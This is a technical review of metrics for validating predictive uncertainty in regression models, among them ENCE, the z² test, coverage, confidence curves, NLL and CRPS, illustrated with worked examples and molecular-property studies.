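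When only the uncertainties had heavy tails, the z² test worked as intended, but the comparison of RMSE with RMV accepted fewer than 80% in the worst case. The z² test remains reliable because a prediction with a very large σ usually has a small z-score. When the errors had heavy tails, both tests became unreliable, accepting only about 65% in the most extreme case. Heavy-tailed averages depend on rare, very large values. A sample often contains none of these, and resampling can't add them, so the intervals are too narrow.

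Real data have the same problem. The two tests disagreed on five of nine data sets from chemistry and materials science. For the atomization energies, the overall RMSE was 26% higher than RMV, with an interval from almost 0 to 68%, while the interval for the average of z² was only 0.94 to 1.01. Removing the 5% of predictions with the largest σ brought the two tests closer to agreement on this data set and two others. The tests agreed on only 14 of a further 33 materials data sets.

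Pernot recommends identifying unreliable cases with a measure of skewness that compares the mean with the median. It is about 0.64 for the squares of Gaussian z-scores, and values above 0.8 are a warning sign. Grouping predictions by σ makes the uncertainties within most bins similar, which largely removes the problem of heavy-tailed uncertainties. But heavy-tailed errors remain in every bin, so Pernot expects ENCE to be unreliable for data with such errors too.

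### Testing coverage at 95%

In *On the good reliability of an interval-based metric to validate prediction uncertainty*, Pernot (2024) proposes using coverage instead, by counting how many outcomes lie within 1.96σ of the prediction and testing whether the fraction is compatible with 95%. The test uses a binomial interval, so it needs no bootstrap.

This works for many heavy-tailed errors because their sharper peaks and heavier tails happen to roughly offset each other at ±1.96σ, as they did at the 90% level for Laplace errors. Pernot found that most of the z-scores in the 33 materials data sets closely followed Student's t-distributions, a family of bell curves whose tails become heavier as a parameter, the degrees of freedom, gets smaller. With more than three degrees of freedom and a correct σ, the interval of ±1.96σ contains between 94.5% and 95.5% of the outcomes.

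The coverage test was usable on 23 of the 33 data sets, compared with 17 for the z² test. Of the 23, 18 passed, and coverage in the other five was at most 97%, so their intervals were only slightly too wide. The two tests agreed on 13 of the 17 data sets where both were usable. Pernot then checked the 18 accepted data sets in 20 bins of σ and rejected at most four bins in any of them. Coverage within bins can therefore replace ENCE when the errors have heavy tails, although it gives less information about the size of any mismatch.

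The advantage holds only at the 95% level. At one standard deviation, coverage was too high in all 33 data sets. A full calibration curve would therefore deviate from the diagonal, and the non-Gaussian shape would register as miscalibration in its AUCE even where the 95% intervals were right. Coverage can also saturate, as *Prediction uncertainty validation for computational chemists* points out. Once every outcome is inside its interval, coverage is 100% whether the intervals are slightly too wide or ten times too wide. Coverage also ignores how far outcomes fall outside their intervals, which is a serious omission if extreme errors are the harmful ones.

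### Simulating a reference value

The formulas for the floors assume Gaussian errors and equal bins. A simulation gives a reference for any score, test set and binning scheme:

1. Keep the model's predictions and σ values for the test set.
2. Draw a new outcome for each case from the model's own predictive distribution. For a Gaussian, this means multiplying σ by a random number from a standard Gaussian and adding the result to μ.
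3. Compute the score on the simulated outcomes, with the same bins or confidence levels as before.
4. Repeat the last two steps about 1,000 times.
5. Find the fraction of simulated scores that are at least as high as the real one.

In each simulation the model is perfectly calibrated by construction, so the simulated scores show what chance alone produces. If only 1% of them reach the real score, chance is unlikely to explain it. *Uncertain of uncertainties?* used 1,000 such simulations to interpret NLL and the rank correlation between errors and uncertainties, neither of which has a fixed target value.

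The simulation assumes that the errors have the same shape as the predictive distribution. This is appropriate for AUCE and MCE, which test that shape. ENCE tests only the variance, so a model with correct variances can fail the comparison just because its errors are heavy-tailed. Pernot repeats the simulation using a t-distribution with six degrees of freedom, scaled to the same variance. With 5,000 predictions and 50 bins, this raises the floor from 5.6% to about 8.2%.

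Two of Pernot's data sets show when this matters. The scores use 20 bins, and the ranges in brackets contain 95% of the simulated scores.

| Data set | Actual ENCE | Reference, Gaussian errors | Reference, t-distributed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 molecules | 0.108 | 0.036 (0.025–0.048) | 0.053 (0.036–0.074) |
| 2,040 materials | 0.097 | 0.058 (0.040–0.077) | 0.083 (0.056–0.115) |

The uncertainties for the molecules are miscalibrated under either assumption. For the materials, the model fails the calibration test if the errors are assumed to be Gaussian and passes if they are assumed to be t-distributed. The z-scores for the materials were close to Gaussian, so the failure is more plausible, but the z-scores for most of the nine data sets in the study were far from Gaussian. Pernot concludes that ENCE generally can't validate a model when the error distribution is unknown, and recommends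 trying at least two distributions.

Another option is to replace the Gaussian random numbers with z-scores drawn from the test set, rescaled so that their squares average 1. Pernot found that the distribution of z-scores often reproduced the real errors better than a Gaussian. This version still assumes that the error distribution has the same shape at every σ, and a test set with few extreme errors will represent the tails poorly.

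Pernot also objects to judging a score by the range of the simulated values, as *Uncertain of uncertainties?* does, because the range leaves out the uncertainty of the real score and depends heavily on the assumed shape. Pernot instead puts a bootstrap interval around the real score and checks whether it contains the average simulated score. Pernot is right about the shape, as the table shows. The objection about uncertainty is less convincing if the question is only whether a calibrated model could have scored this high, since the simulated scores already include the variation between test sets.

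Bootstrapping tends to inflate ENCE because the gaps in the real data already contain noise, and resampling adds more. For a calibrated Gaussian model, the resampled scores average about √2 times the original, so an ENCE of 5.6% would become about 8%. Pernot uses a bootstrap that adjusts for bias, but a simple interval around ENCE still needs caution.

### Comparing two models

Suppose model A has an ENCE of 6% and model B has 7% on the same test set. To judge whether the difference could be due to chance, the analyst can bootstrap the difference itself:

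1. Draw test cases with replacement until the new set is as large as the original.
2. Score both models on these same cases, sorting each model's predictions into bins again.
3. Record the difference between the two scores.
4. Repeat at least 1,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

If the interval excludes zero, the difference is probably not due to chance alone. Using the same cases for both models matters because a hard case often produces a large error in both, and this shared variation cancels out when one model's score is subtracted from the other's. If cases are related, the analyst should resample whole groups. For example, an object detector's errors within one image may be correlated, so the analyst should resample images rather than objects.

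Both models need the same number of bins, and Pernot advises comparing ENCE only between data sets of the same size. With these precautions, the binning scheme may have little effect on a ranking. *A Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification Techniques in Deep Learning* (Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods for detecting an irregular heartbeat on a test set of about 15,000 recordings. Several versions of the classification score, with different kinds of binning or smoothing, ranked the methods in much the same order.

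The size of an improvement is harder to estimate than its direction, because the floor doesn't cancel when one score is subtracted from another. In the first table of this section, correcting a σ that is 5% too large lowers the true ENCE by 4.8 percentage points, but the expected reduction on 5,000 predictions is 2.4 points with 10 bins and 0.7 with 100. Gruber and Buettner (2022), in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, found the same bias in classification. Small test sets inflated the scores of well-calibrated models the most, and the estimated benefit of recalibration was sometimes negative.

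They instead measure the change in a proper scoring rule, and prove that it equals the change in a corresponding calibration error, provided that recalibration never turns two different forecasts into the same one. Multiplying every σ by a constant meets this condition. The Dawid–Sebastiani score, the average of z² + ln σ², is suitable for forecasts of a mean and a variance and needs no bins. It is still sensitive to extreme errors because it contains z². The change in score also measures only the change in calibration, so a model can improve a great deal and still be poorly calibrated.

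## What both checks leave out

More data and better binning make the scores more reliable, but a model can pass both checks and still be little help in deciding which predictions to trust. Suppose a weather model's temperature errors are Gaussian, with a standard deviation (σ) of 0.5 °C on settled days and 2 °C on changeable days, and both kinds of day are equally common. An informed model outputs the correct σ for each day. A constant model predicts the same temperatures but outputs σ = 1.46 °C every day, the root mean square of 0.5 and 2.

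### Constant uncertainty

The constant model has an ENCE of 0 because all its predictions have a σ of 1.46 and their RMSE is also 1.46. *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics* points out that a model with constant σ passes the error-based check whenever it is calibrated on average.

The model's Gaussian intervals are less accurate, with an AUCE of 0.10, because the pooled errors mix a narrow and a wide Gaussian. The modeller can correct this by using the pooled error distribution instead of a Gaussian. Coverage is then exact at every level, and AUCE, MCE and ENCE are all 0.

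The corrected 90% intervals extend 2.56 °C on either side of every prediction. They contain practically all the outcomes on settled days, when 0.82 °C would be enough to contain 90%, but only 80% on changeable days. Scalia and colleagues describe such an uncertainty as perfectly calibrated but not very useful, since it doesn't depend on the input.

Tied values of σ also make the bins arbitrary. Sorting by σ usually leaves tied predictions in their original order, so if the data file listed all the settled days first, two equal bins would separate the two kinds of day and ENCE would be 0.51. Shuffling the file would bring ENCE back to about 0. Ties are common after isotonic recalibration, which can turn a continuous range of uncertainties into a few distinct values. The 13,885 atomization energies from the first section have only 138 distinct values of σ. Pernot randomly reordered them 1,000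 times and found that the order had little effect on the results in that case.

### Sharpness and dispersion

Between two equally well-calibrated models, the sharper one is better. The average variance, which Kuleshov and colleagues use to measure sharpness, is 2.125 for both weather models, so it can't separate them. If σ² matches the mean squared error in every bin, its average equals the mean squared error of the whole data set. Any two models with the same predicted means and an ENCE of 0 therefore have the same average variance.

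The average σ does differ, at 1.25 °C for the informed model and 1.46 °C for the constant one, which gives Gaussian 90% intervals with average widths of 4.1 and 4.8 °C. But neither has a target value, because the smallest achievable σ depends on how predictable the weather is.

Dispersion is how much σ varies between predictions, measured by the coefficient of variation of σ. It is 0 for the constant model and 0.75/1.25 = 0.6 for the informed one. But the coin-tossing model from the earlier section, whose σ is 0.5 or 2 at random, also has a dispersion of 0.6. High dispersion shows only that the uncertainties differ, which is useful only if errors are typically larger when σ is larger.

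The right amount of dispersion also depends on the data. If every measurement in a laboratory has the same noise and the model is equally accurate everywhere, σ should be constant. Scalia and colleagues therefore use dispersion to check that one method isn't better calibrated than another merely because its uncertainties vary less, rather than as a score. The methods they compared differed little in dispersion.

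### Ranking predictions by uncertainty

Sometimes a user needs only the order of the uncertainties. A chemist who can afford to recompute 100 molecules with a slower, more accurate method wants to find the 100 least reliable predictions, and the exact size of σ doesn't matter. The confidence curve tests this order:

1. Sort the test predictions by σ.
2. Compute the mean absolute error, or the RMSE, of the whole set.
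3. Remove the 1% of predictions with the highest σ and compute the error of the rest.
4. Keep removing predictions, and plot the error against the fraction removed.

The curve falls if the predictions with high σ tend to have large errors. For the informed weather model, the RMSE drops from 1.46 to 0.5 °C once all the changeable days are removed. For the constant model, the order of removal is arbitrary, so the curve stays roughly flat.

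For comparison, analysts usually plot an oracle curve, which removes predictions in order of their actual errors, largest first. No ordering by σ can lower the remaining error more. In the ten-prediction data set, the mean absolute error is 1.89. Removing the five predictions with σ = 2 lowers it to 0.78, and removing the five with the largest errors lowers it to 0.58.

Scalia and colleagues call the area between the two curves the area under the confidence-oracle error (AUCO). In computer vision, the curve is known as a sparsification plot and the area as the area under the sparsification error (AUSE). Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep regression*, give a formula for it:

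AUSE = ∫₀¹ [MAE(α) − MAE_oracle(α)] / MAE(0) dα

MAE(α) is the mean absolute error after removing the fraction α with the highest σ, and MAE_oracle(α) is the same for the oracle.

Scalia and colleagues do not divide AUCO by MAE(0), so it still depends on the overall size of a model's errors. If one model's errors are all half as large as another's and the ranking is the same, its AUCO is half as large too. Subtracting the oracle, which they argue makes models with different errors comparable, therefore does so only partly. Dividing by MAE(0), as in the formula for AUSE, removes this effect.

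Neither version tests the size of σ. If the modeller multiplies every σ in the ten-prediction data set by ten, the order of the predictions stays the same, so the confidence curve, AUCO and AUSE don't change either. But even the 50% intervals then contain all ten outcomes, and ENCE rises from 0.46 to 0.87.

An AUSE of 0 is also an unrealistic target. To match the oracle, a model would have to predict the size of each individual error, whereas σ describes only the typical size. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues computed AUSE for the true distributions behind their simulated data and got 0.59 when the noise was constant and 0.23 when it varied with the input. With constant noise, σ is the same for every prediction and can't order them, and a random order gives about 0.57 on average with Gaussian errors.

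A model can come close to the oracle if its errors are always about ±σ, like those in the earlier constructed example. This happens in one of the simulated data sets, where outcomes lie with equal probability on two branches, one above and one below a central line. The best-fitting single Gaussian has its mean on the central line and a σ equal to the distance to either branch. An ensemble summarised by one Gaussian had an AUSE of 0.007, far better than the 0.58 of a more flexible model that could represent both branches. But its NLL was much worse, at 0.81 compared with −0.65, because its Gaussian was densest where outcomes rarely fell.

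Pernot (2022), in *Confidence curves for UQ validation*, recommends replacing the oracle with a reference curve based on the stated uncertainties. The analyst simulates errors from the stated σ, as is done for the ENCE reference values, and averages the confidence curves from several hundred repetitions. If σ is right, the real curve should lie close to this average. Multiplying every σ by ten would raise the reference curve tenfold and leave the real curve unchanged, so the comparison tests calibration as well as ranking. When the curves are computed with the RMSE, the position of the reference doesn't depend on the assumed shape of the error distribution.

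Random-forest predictions for 2,040 materials show the difference. Before recalibration, the uncertainties were too large by a factor of about √2. The total distance between the real and reference curves was 9.5, whereas a calibrated model would rarely exceed 1.1. The original developers' recalibration reduced the distance to 1.5, still above the new limit of 0.91, but did not bring the confidence curve any closer to the oracle. Simply dividing every σ by √2 gave a distance of 0.77, within its limit of 0.83.

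The confidence curve also doesn't require dividing the data into bins, only choosing how many predictions to remove at a time. In another materials data set, Pernot found a cluster of predictions with σ around 0.01 and errors below 10⁻⁸. A check with 20 bins did not reveal the cluster, but the confidence curve dropped abruptly to zero there.

### Particular kinds of input

The error-based check assumes that predictions with the same σ can be grouped together. Suppose a weather model assigns σ = 2 °C to 1,000 forecasts, half for coastal stations and half for mountain stations. The errors are Gaussian, but smaller on the coast.

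| Stations | True standard deviation of the errors | Average z² | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal | 1.2 °C | 0.36 | 99% |
| Mountain | 2.56 °C | 1.64 | 80% |
| All | 2.0 °C | 1.00 | 90% |

Apart from sampling noise, ENCE is 0 and AUCE is only 0.04. But a mountain guide using these forecasts would find the temperature outside the 90% interval 20% of the time, instead of the expected 10%.

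Recalibration by σ can't correct this. *Can bin-wise scaling improve consistency and adaptivity of prediction uncertainty* (2023) studies a method that estimates a separate scaling factor for each bin of σ. Here all the forecasts fall in one bin and get a factor of 1.

To find the problem, the analyst has to group the forecasts by something other than σ. Any of the earlier measures can then be applied to the groups. Pernot notes that the formula for ENCE works with any grouping, and Walker and colleagues apply UCE, ENCE and QCE to separate regions of the input space. The forecasts above have an ENCE of 0.34 when grouped by station type.

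Pernot made this kind of comparison for the atomization energies, using 100 bins of about 139 molecules each. For each bin, Pernot computed the average of z² with a 95% bootstrap interval and checked whether the interval contained 1. A calibrated model should pass in about 95% of the bins. The model passed in 86% when the molecules were grouped by σ, but in only 60% when they were grouped by molecular mass and 62% by the fraction of heteroatoms (atoms other than carbon and hydrogen). For many of the lighter molecules, the average z² was around 0.5, so σ was about 1.4 times too large.

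Choosing the feature takes some knowledge of the subject. An image or a molecular graph has no obvious axis to divide into bins, so Pernot suggests binning by a summary such as mass, by the output of an algorithm that reduces the inputs to a few dimensions, or by the predicted value. The predicted value is always available, but it can be strongly correlated with the errors and produce misleading patterns. Random groups don't require choosing a feature, but a check that uses them will probably miss a fault confined to one kind of input, and it won't explain any fault it finds.

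The grouping must not use the outcome, because even a perfectly calibrated model would then appear miscalibrated. Bench and colleagues compared calibration over all heart recordings with calibration among those with and without an irregular heartbeat. For one recalibrated network, the calibration error was 0.048 overall but 0.338 and 0.229 in the two groups. They conclude that good overall scores hid poor reliability within each class, but this comparison overstates the problem. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 recordings an 80% probability of an irregular heartbeat, about 80 of them should have one. Among the recordings that do have one, the fraction is 100% by definition. Grouping regression predictions by the true value causes a similar distortion, because the model will have predicted too low for a disproportionate number of the highest outcomes.

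### Searching for regions with the wrong coverage

The same problem affects conformal prediction, a family of methods that use errors on held-out data to set the width of the intervals. *Local Conformal Predictions for Calibrated Surrogates* (2026) describes a version in which each interval's width is proportional to σ, with a multiplier chosen to give the right coverage. Coverage over the whole data set is then right even if σ is wrong or the errors aren't Gaussian, as long as the new data resemble the held-out data. But the method doesn't guarantee the right coverage in any particular region. With the weather stations, it would leave coverage at about 99% on the coast and 80% in the mountains.

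Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, treat the search for such regions as a classification problem:

1. For each test case, record whether the outcome fell inside its 90% interval.
2. Train a classifier on part of the test set to predict this yes-or-no result from the input.
3. On the remaining cases, compare the classifier's score with that of a constant forecast of 90%, using a proper scoring rule.
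4. Repeat with different parts held out, so that every case is scored by a classifier that wasn't trained on it.

If coverage is 90% for every input, no classifier can beat the constant 90% forecast on average. If a classifier does beat it, coverage is too high or too low for some inputs. Braun and colleagues call the improvement the excess risk of the target coverage (ERT).

With a suitable scoring rule, ERT estimates the average gap between the coverage at each input and the target coverage. For the weather stations, a classifier that learned to distinguish the coast from the mountains would give a value of nearly 10 percentage points. A weaker classifier would give a smaller value, so the result is a lower limit on the average gap, apart from sampling error. A value near zero may mean that coverage is right everywhere or that the classifier missed the pattern.

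Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, also search without predefined groups, but for classification models. They train a network to place inputs close together when the predicted probabilities are wrong in the same direction, then average the errors of neighbouring inputs. A penalty prevents the network from isolating single points, which would make random noise look like miscalibration. They tested the method on 10,000 simulated points in three clusters, with the model overconfident in one and underconfident in another. The overall calibration curve looked nearly perfect, but the estimated local errors correlated at 0.95 with the true ones. In regression, z² − 1 could replace the classification error, although its large random variation would make local averages noisy.

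The amount of data in each group limits all these checks. Pernot found that a bootstrap interval for the average z² needs at least 100 predictions per bin to be reasonably reliable, and about 1,000 if the errors have heavy tails. Splitting 5,000 predictions by two features with ten bins each leaves only 50 per group, which gives coverage at the 90% level a standard error of 4.2 percentage points.

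Looking for the worst group makes the noise more misleading. If true coverage is 90% in each of 20 groups of 50 predictions, the lowest observed coverage will be about 81% on average. Braun and colleagues give a similar warning about worst-slab coverage, which is the lowest coverage found across many slices of the input space.

Related cases reduce the effective amount of data further. *Reliability-Centered Evaluation of Sparse Longitudinal CT Lesion-Size Forecasting with Conformal Interval Calibration* (2026) forecasts lesion size on medical scans and reports results separately for the chest, the abdomen and other sites. There were few test patients, and several lesions could come from the same patient. The researchers decided in advance to treat the comparisons between sites as exploratory and did not formally test them.

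### What proper scoring rules add

NLL and CRPS need no groups or bins, and they assess the whole forecast at once. In terms of z-scores, the average NLL of Gaussian forecasts is

NLL = ½ ln(2π) + average of ln σ + ½ × average of z²

If z² averages 1, only the average of ln σ differs between models.

For the informed weather model, ln 0.5 and ln 2 cancel, so the average of ln σ is 0 and the NLL is 0.92 + 0 + 0.5 = 1.42. For the constant model, ln 1.46 is 0.38 and the NLL is 1.80. Both have an ENCE of 0, but the model that distinguishes between settled and changeable days has the lower, and therefore better, NLL.

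Varying σ lowers NLL only when the variation matches the errors. The coin-tossing model's errors all have a standard deviation of 1, so its random uncertainties give an NLL of 1.80 after σ scaling, while a constant σ of 1 would give 1.42. Dispersion doesn't distinguish this model from the informed one, because it is 0.6 for both.

CRPS reflects the same distinction. All the forecasts in the next table have the same predicted temperatures and errors. The last forecast has the right pattern of uncertainties, but each σ is 40% too small.

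| Forecast | ENCE | AUCE | NLL | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right σ (0.5 or 2), Gaussian | 0 | 0 | 1.42 | 0.71 °C |
| Same forecast distribution every day, matching the pooled errors | 0 | 0 | 1.67 | 0.76 °C |
| Constant σ of 1.46, Gaussian | 0 | 0.10 | 1.80 | 0.78 °C |
| σ of 0.3 or 1.2, Gaussian | 0.67 | 0.16 | 1.80 | 0.74 °C |

The first two forecasts pass both calibration checks perfectly, so the 0.25 difference in their NLL comes entirely from how informative they are. The constant Gaussian's NLL is worse by a further 0.13 because its shape is wrong.

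The last two have the same NLL, but one has a σ of the right overall size that contains no information about the day, while the other has informative uncertainties that are too small. A developer could lower the NLL from 1.80 to 1.42 either by teaching the model to recognise changeable days or by multiplying every σ by 1.67, and the score alone doesn't distinguish the two.

Accuracy also affects the NLL. If the constant model's errors and σ were both half as large, its NLL would fall by ln 2, or 0.69, to 1.10, better than the informed model's 1.42.

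Recalibration on held-out data can help separate the causes. Scaling σ would bring the last forecast down to 1.42, so all of its excess was miscalibration. Scaling would leave the constant Gaussian at 1.80 because its z² already averages 1. Isotonic regression would lower that to 1.67 by correcting the shape of the distribution, and only a more informative σ could reduce it further.

NLL and CRPS can also rank imperfect forecasts differently. The constant forecast with the pooled shape scores better on NLL than the one with small but informative uncertainties, but worse on CRPS. Both are proper scoring rules, which guarantees only that the true distribution scores best on average. NLL penalises outcomes far in the tails more heavily because, for a Gaussian, it grows with the square of the error, whereas CRPS grows roughly in proportion to the error. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified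 Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* tests how metrics respond to known faults by distorting perfectly calibrated predictions.

Neither score has a fixed value that indicates a good model. The true distributions in two of the data sets simulated by Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues had NLLs of −0.90 and −0.15. Both scores also depend on the units, so converting a forecast from Celsius to Fahrenheit adds 0.59 to its NLL and multiplies its CRPS by 1.8. The scores are therefore most useful for comparing models on the same test set.

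### Choosing a measure

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Do the 90% intervals contain 90% of the outcomes? | Coverage at the 90% level |
| Are the intervals right at every confidence level? | Calibration curve and AUCE, with MCE for the worst level |
| Do errors have the stated size when σ is small and when it is large? | Error-based plot and ENCE |
| Are the predictions too high or too low on average? | Average z-score and the one-sided calibration curve |
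| How much does σ vary between predictions? | Dispersion |
| Does removing the most uncertain predictions reduce the error? | Confidence curve, with AUCO or AUSE |
| Are the uncertainties right for a known kind of input, such as light molecules? | Average z², ENCE or coverage within that group |
| Is coverage wrong for some kind of input that nobody has identified? | ERT |
| Which of two models gives better forecasts overall? | NLL or CRPS on the same test set |

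## What the checks said about the same trained models

Several studies have applied both kinds of check to the same trained models, so their results show how often the choice of measure changes the conclusion. Scalia and colleagues compared three methods of estimating uncertainty in two test settings. They computed AUCE, MCE and ENCE separately for epistemic, aleatoric and total uncertainty, so 18 sets of uncertainties have all three scores.

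### Three methods on QM9

The models predicted the formation enthalpies of 131,722 small organic molecules from QM9, a public collection of quantum-chemical calculations. Each was a graph neural network, which treats a molecule as atoms connected by bonds. The researchers trained 15 networks for the ensemble and another 15 for bootstrapping, and ran the MC-Dropout network 150 times on each molecule. They used 80% of the molecules for training, 10% for validation and 10% (about 13,170) for testing.

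They first split the data at random, so the test molecules resembled the training molecules.

| Method | Uncertainty | AUCE | MCE | ENCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC-Dropout | Epistemic | 44.79 | 0.85 | 4001.6 |
| | Aleatoric | 29.44 | 0.50 | 416.5 |
| | Total | 28.74 | 0.48 | 394.7 |
| Ensemble | Epistemic | 2.62 | 0.087 | 64.7 |
| | Aleatoric | 19.90 | 0.33 | 291.4 |
| | Total | 3.62 | 0.061 | 34.0 |
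| Bootstrapping | Epistemic | 1.36 | 0.051 | 30.5 |
| | Aleatoric | 31.31 | 0.53 | 554.6 |
| | Total | 1.69 | 0.044 | 24.8 |

AUCE and ENCE appear to be percentages here, while MCE is a fraction. For example, an AUCE of 19.90% and an MCE of 0.33 are almost exactly what Gaussian errors would give if σ were half its true value.

For each kind of uncertainty, all three measures rank the three methods in the same order. Bootstrapping has the best epistemic and total uncertainties, and the ensemble has the best aleatoric ones. Scalia and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of check "always rank models in the same order".

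The measures agree when comparing methods, but not when choosing which uncertainty to report. For the ensemble, going from epistemic to total uncertainty raises AUCE from 2.62 to 3.62 but lowers MCE from 0.087 to 0.061 and ENCE from 64.7 to 34.0. Bootstrapping shows the same pattern. MCE and ENCE rank all nine rows of the table identically, so the disagreement is between AUCE and the other two measures, not between confidence-based and error-based checks.

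A labeling error in the paper makes this easy to miss. In discussing the error-based check, Scalia and colleagues compare the ensemble and bootstrapping by their "AUCE" of 64.7 and 30.5, but these are ENCE values. They also write there that total uncertainty always has a better AUCE than either of its parts, which is true of ENCE but not of AUCE.

### Why total uncertainty had a worse AUCE

Adding the aleatoric variance can only increase σ, so coverage rises or stays the same at every confidence level. With epistemic uncertainty alone, the ensemble's coverage was about right below the 50% level and too low above it. The larger σ reduced the shortfall at high levels, which improved MCE. But it also made coverage too high at levels where it had been about right, so the average gap grew.

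The ratio of MCE to AUCE shows the same change. It was 3.3 for the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty, because the miscalibration was concentrated at high confidence levels. It was 1.7 for the total uncertainty, which is close to the ratio expected when every σ is wrong by the same modest factor.

ENCE improved because it depends on squared errors, which are dominated by the largest errors. Coverage that is accurate at middle confidence levels but too low at high ones indicates that the z-scores have heavier tails than a Gaussian. For such errors, a σ that gives accurate 50% intervals is smaller than the RMSE, so increasing it brings RMV closer to RMSE. The ensemble's total uncertainty is therefore the better choice for a chemist who needs 95% intervals or a variance, although the epistemic uncertainty alone gives better 50% intervals.

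Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the ensemble's rise of 1.0, because even a perfectly calibrated model would have an AUCE of only about 0.3 on the table's scale with 13,170 test molecules. Bootstrapping's rise, from 1.36 to 1.69, is less certain.

The aleatoric uncertainties were far too small for all three methods. Scalia and colleagues suggest that most of the error came from the networks' imperfect fit rather than noise in the data. The error-based plot showed, as the coverage plot could not, that the stated variance and the mean squared error had a correlation of at least 0.90 across bins for the ensemble and bootstrapping. Rescaling σ might therefore correct much of the problem.

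Bootstrapping was better calibrated than the ensemble but less accurate, with a mean absolute error of 0.89 kcal/mol against 0.74. Its total uncertainties were also slightly worse at ranking the predictions, with an AUCO of 19.1 against 17.0. Each bootstrapped network is trained on only about 63% of the distinct training molecules, which makes it less accurate but also makes the networks differ more. Scalia and colleagues credit this diversity for the better epistemic uncertainties.

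### Unfamiliar molecules

Chemists often want predictions for molecules unlike any in the training data. To imitate this, Scalia and colleagues grouped the molecules by scaffold, meaning a molecule's rings and the links between them. They placed each group entirely in the training, validation or test set, then retrained and retested the models. The table compares the total uncertainties under the two splits.

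| Method | Mean absolute error (kcal/mol) | AUCE | MCE | ENCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC-Dropout, random | 0.97 | 28.74 | 0.48 | 394.7 |
| MC-Dropout, scaffold | 1.49 | 36.70 | 0.64 | 687.2 |
| Ensemble, random | 0.74 | 3.62 | 0.061 | 34.0 |
| Ensemble, scaffold | 1.21 | 8.10 | 0.13 | 61.2 |
| Bootstrapping, random | 0.89 | 1.69 | 0.044 | 24.8 |
| Bootstrapping, scaffold | 1.43 | 7.50 | 0.11 | 50.9 |

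The errors of the ensemble and bootstrapping grew by about 60%, and their uncertainties did not grow enough to match. AUCE more than doubled for the ensemble and more than quadrupled for bootstrapping, while ENCE roughly doubled for both. A good calibration score on a random split is therefore weak evidence that a model will be well calibrated on new types of molecules.

The measures no longer gave conflicting results for total uncertainty. Coverage with epistemic uncertainty alone was now too low at nearly every level, so a larger σ improved coverage throughout the curve. Total uncertainty scored better than either of its parts on AUCE, MCE and ENCE for all three methods. The three measures ranked all nine sets of uncertainties in the same order.

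Scalia and colleagues recommend the error-based check when the test set is large enough to fill every bin, because it compares σ directly with the error and isotonic recalibration can't make a random σ pass it. They recommend the confidence-based check when few predictions have a high σ, as in their data. Their error-based plots were erratic at high σ, and they couldn't tell whether the uncertainties were wrong there or the data were too sparse.

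Sparse data are a good reason to distrust the last few points on the plot, but they don't justify dropping the check. Even with 100 equal bins of about 130 molecules each, a calibrated model with Gaussian errors would have an ENCE of only about 5%, whereas the lowest value in the researchers' tables is 24.8%.

### Miscalibration that cancels out

The three measures mostly agreed on QM9 because the methods differed greatly in the overall size of their uncertainties. *Uncertain of uncertainties?* describes models whose uncertainties are about the right size overall but wrong at most individual values of σ.

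The researchers trained nine random forests, each on between 100 and 150,000 molecules, to predict logP, a measure of how a substance divides between an oily liquid and water. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, and the researchers used the variance between the trees as σ². They split the 5,000 test molecules into 20 bins of 250. They then fitted a straight line to RMSE against RMV instead of computing ENCE. The ideal line has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0.

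The table shows five of the nine models. The point where the line crosses the diagonal follows from the slope and intercept.

| Training molecules | Miscalibration area | Slope | Intercept | Crosses the diagonal at | Overall RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.63 | 1.29 |
| 500 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 1.25 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
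| 150,000 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

All seven models trained on at least 1,000 molecules had a miscalibration area of 0.00 or 0.01, close to what a perfectly calibrated model would get on a test set of this size. But their slopes were between 0.55 and 0.69, so the errors varied much less than the uncertainties implied, with low values of σ being too low and high values too high.

These faults cancelled out because each line crossed the diagonal close to the model's overall RMSE, with overconfident predictions on one side and underconfident ones on the other. For the two models with the least training data, the lines crossed well above the overall RMSE. Most of their bins were overconfident, and this showed up in the miscalibration area.

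Pooled checks can also give conflicting results. Of the seven models with near-perfect areas, only three had a z-score variance compatible with 1.

The miscalibration area also does not always reflect an improvement. The researchers trained a graph neural network on 150,000 molecules to predict logP, and derived σ from the distance between each test molecule and its ten nearest training molecules in the network's internal representation. The resulting uncertainties varied too little, and the error-based line had a slope of 1.85. A more flexible formula for converting distance into variance brought the points much closer to the diagonal, but the miscalibration area hardly changed from its original 0.05.

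A fitted line can be misleading too. For a network trained on 10,000 molecules, the slope was 1.12 and the intercept −0.05, both near their ideal values. But the points were so scattered that the line explained only 31% of their variation, and below an RMV of 0.34 they showed almost no pattern. The rank correlation between σ and the size of the errors was close to zero, at −0.04, although errors in the plot did tend to be larger at the very highest uncertainties.

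The paper concludes that error-based calibration is the best of the methods it compared. Its results support this for users who want to know whether a particular σ is right. Most of the useful detail came from the plot rather than a summary number. The paper did not test whether error-based calibration is also better for users who need accurate 90% intervals.

### Cases where the checks agree

In the same study, a distance-based model scored better than an evidential model on both checks when predicting the ionization energies of transition-metal complexes, which are molecules built around a metal atom. The distance-based model was an ordinary network whose σ came from distances to the training data. The evidential model was a network that output the parameters of a distribution over possible means and variances. The distance-based model had a miscalibration area of 0.02 and a slope of 0.85,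 compared with 0.07 and 0.27 for the evidential model.

As described earlier, the evidential model's highest uncertainties were much too large, but its uncertainties ranked the errors better, with a rank correlation of 0.41 against 0.22. The researchers note that it could still be the better choice for someone who only wants to select predictions with low errors.

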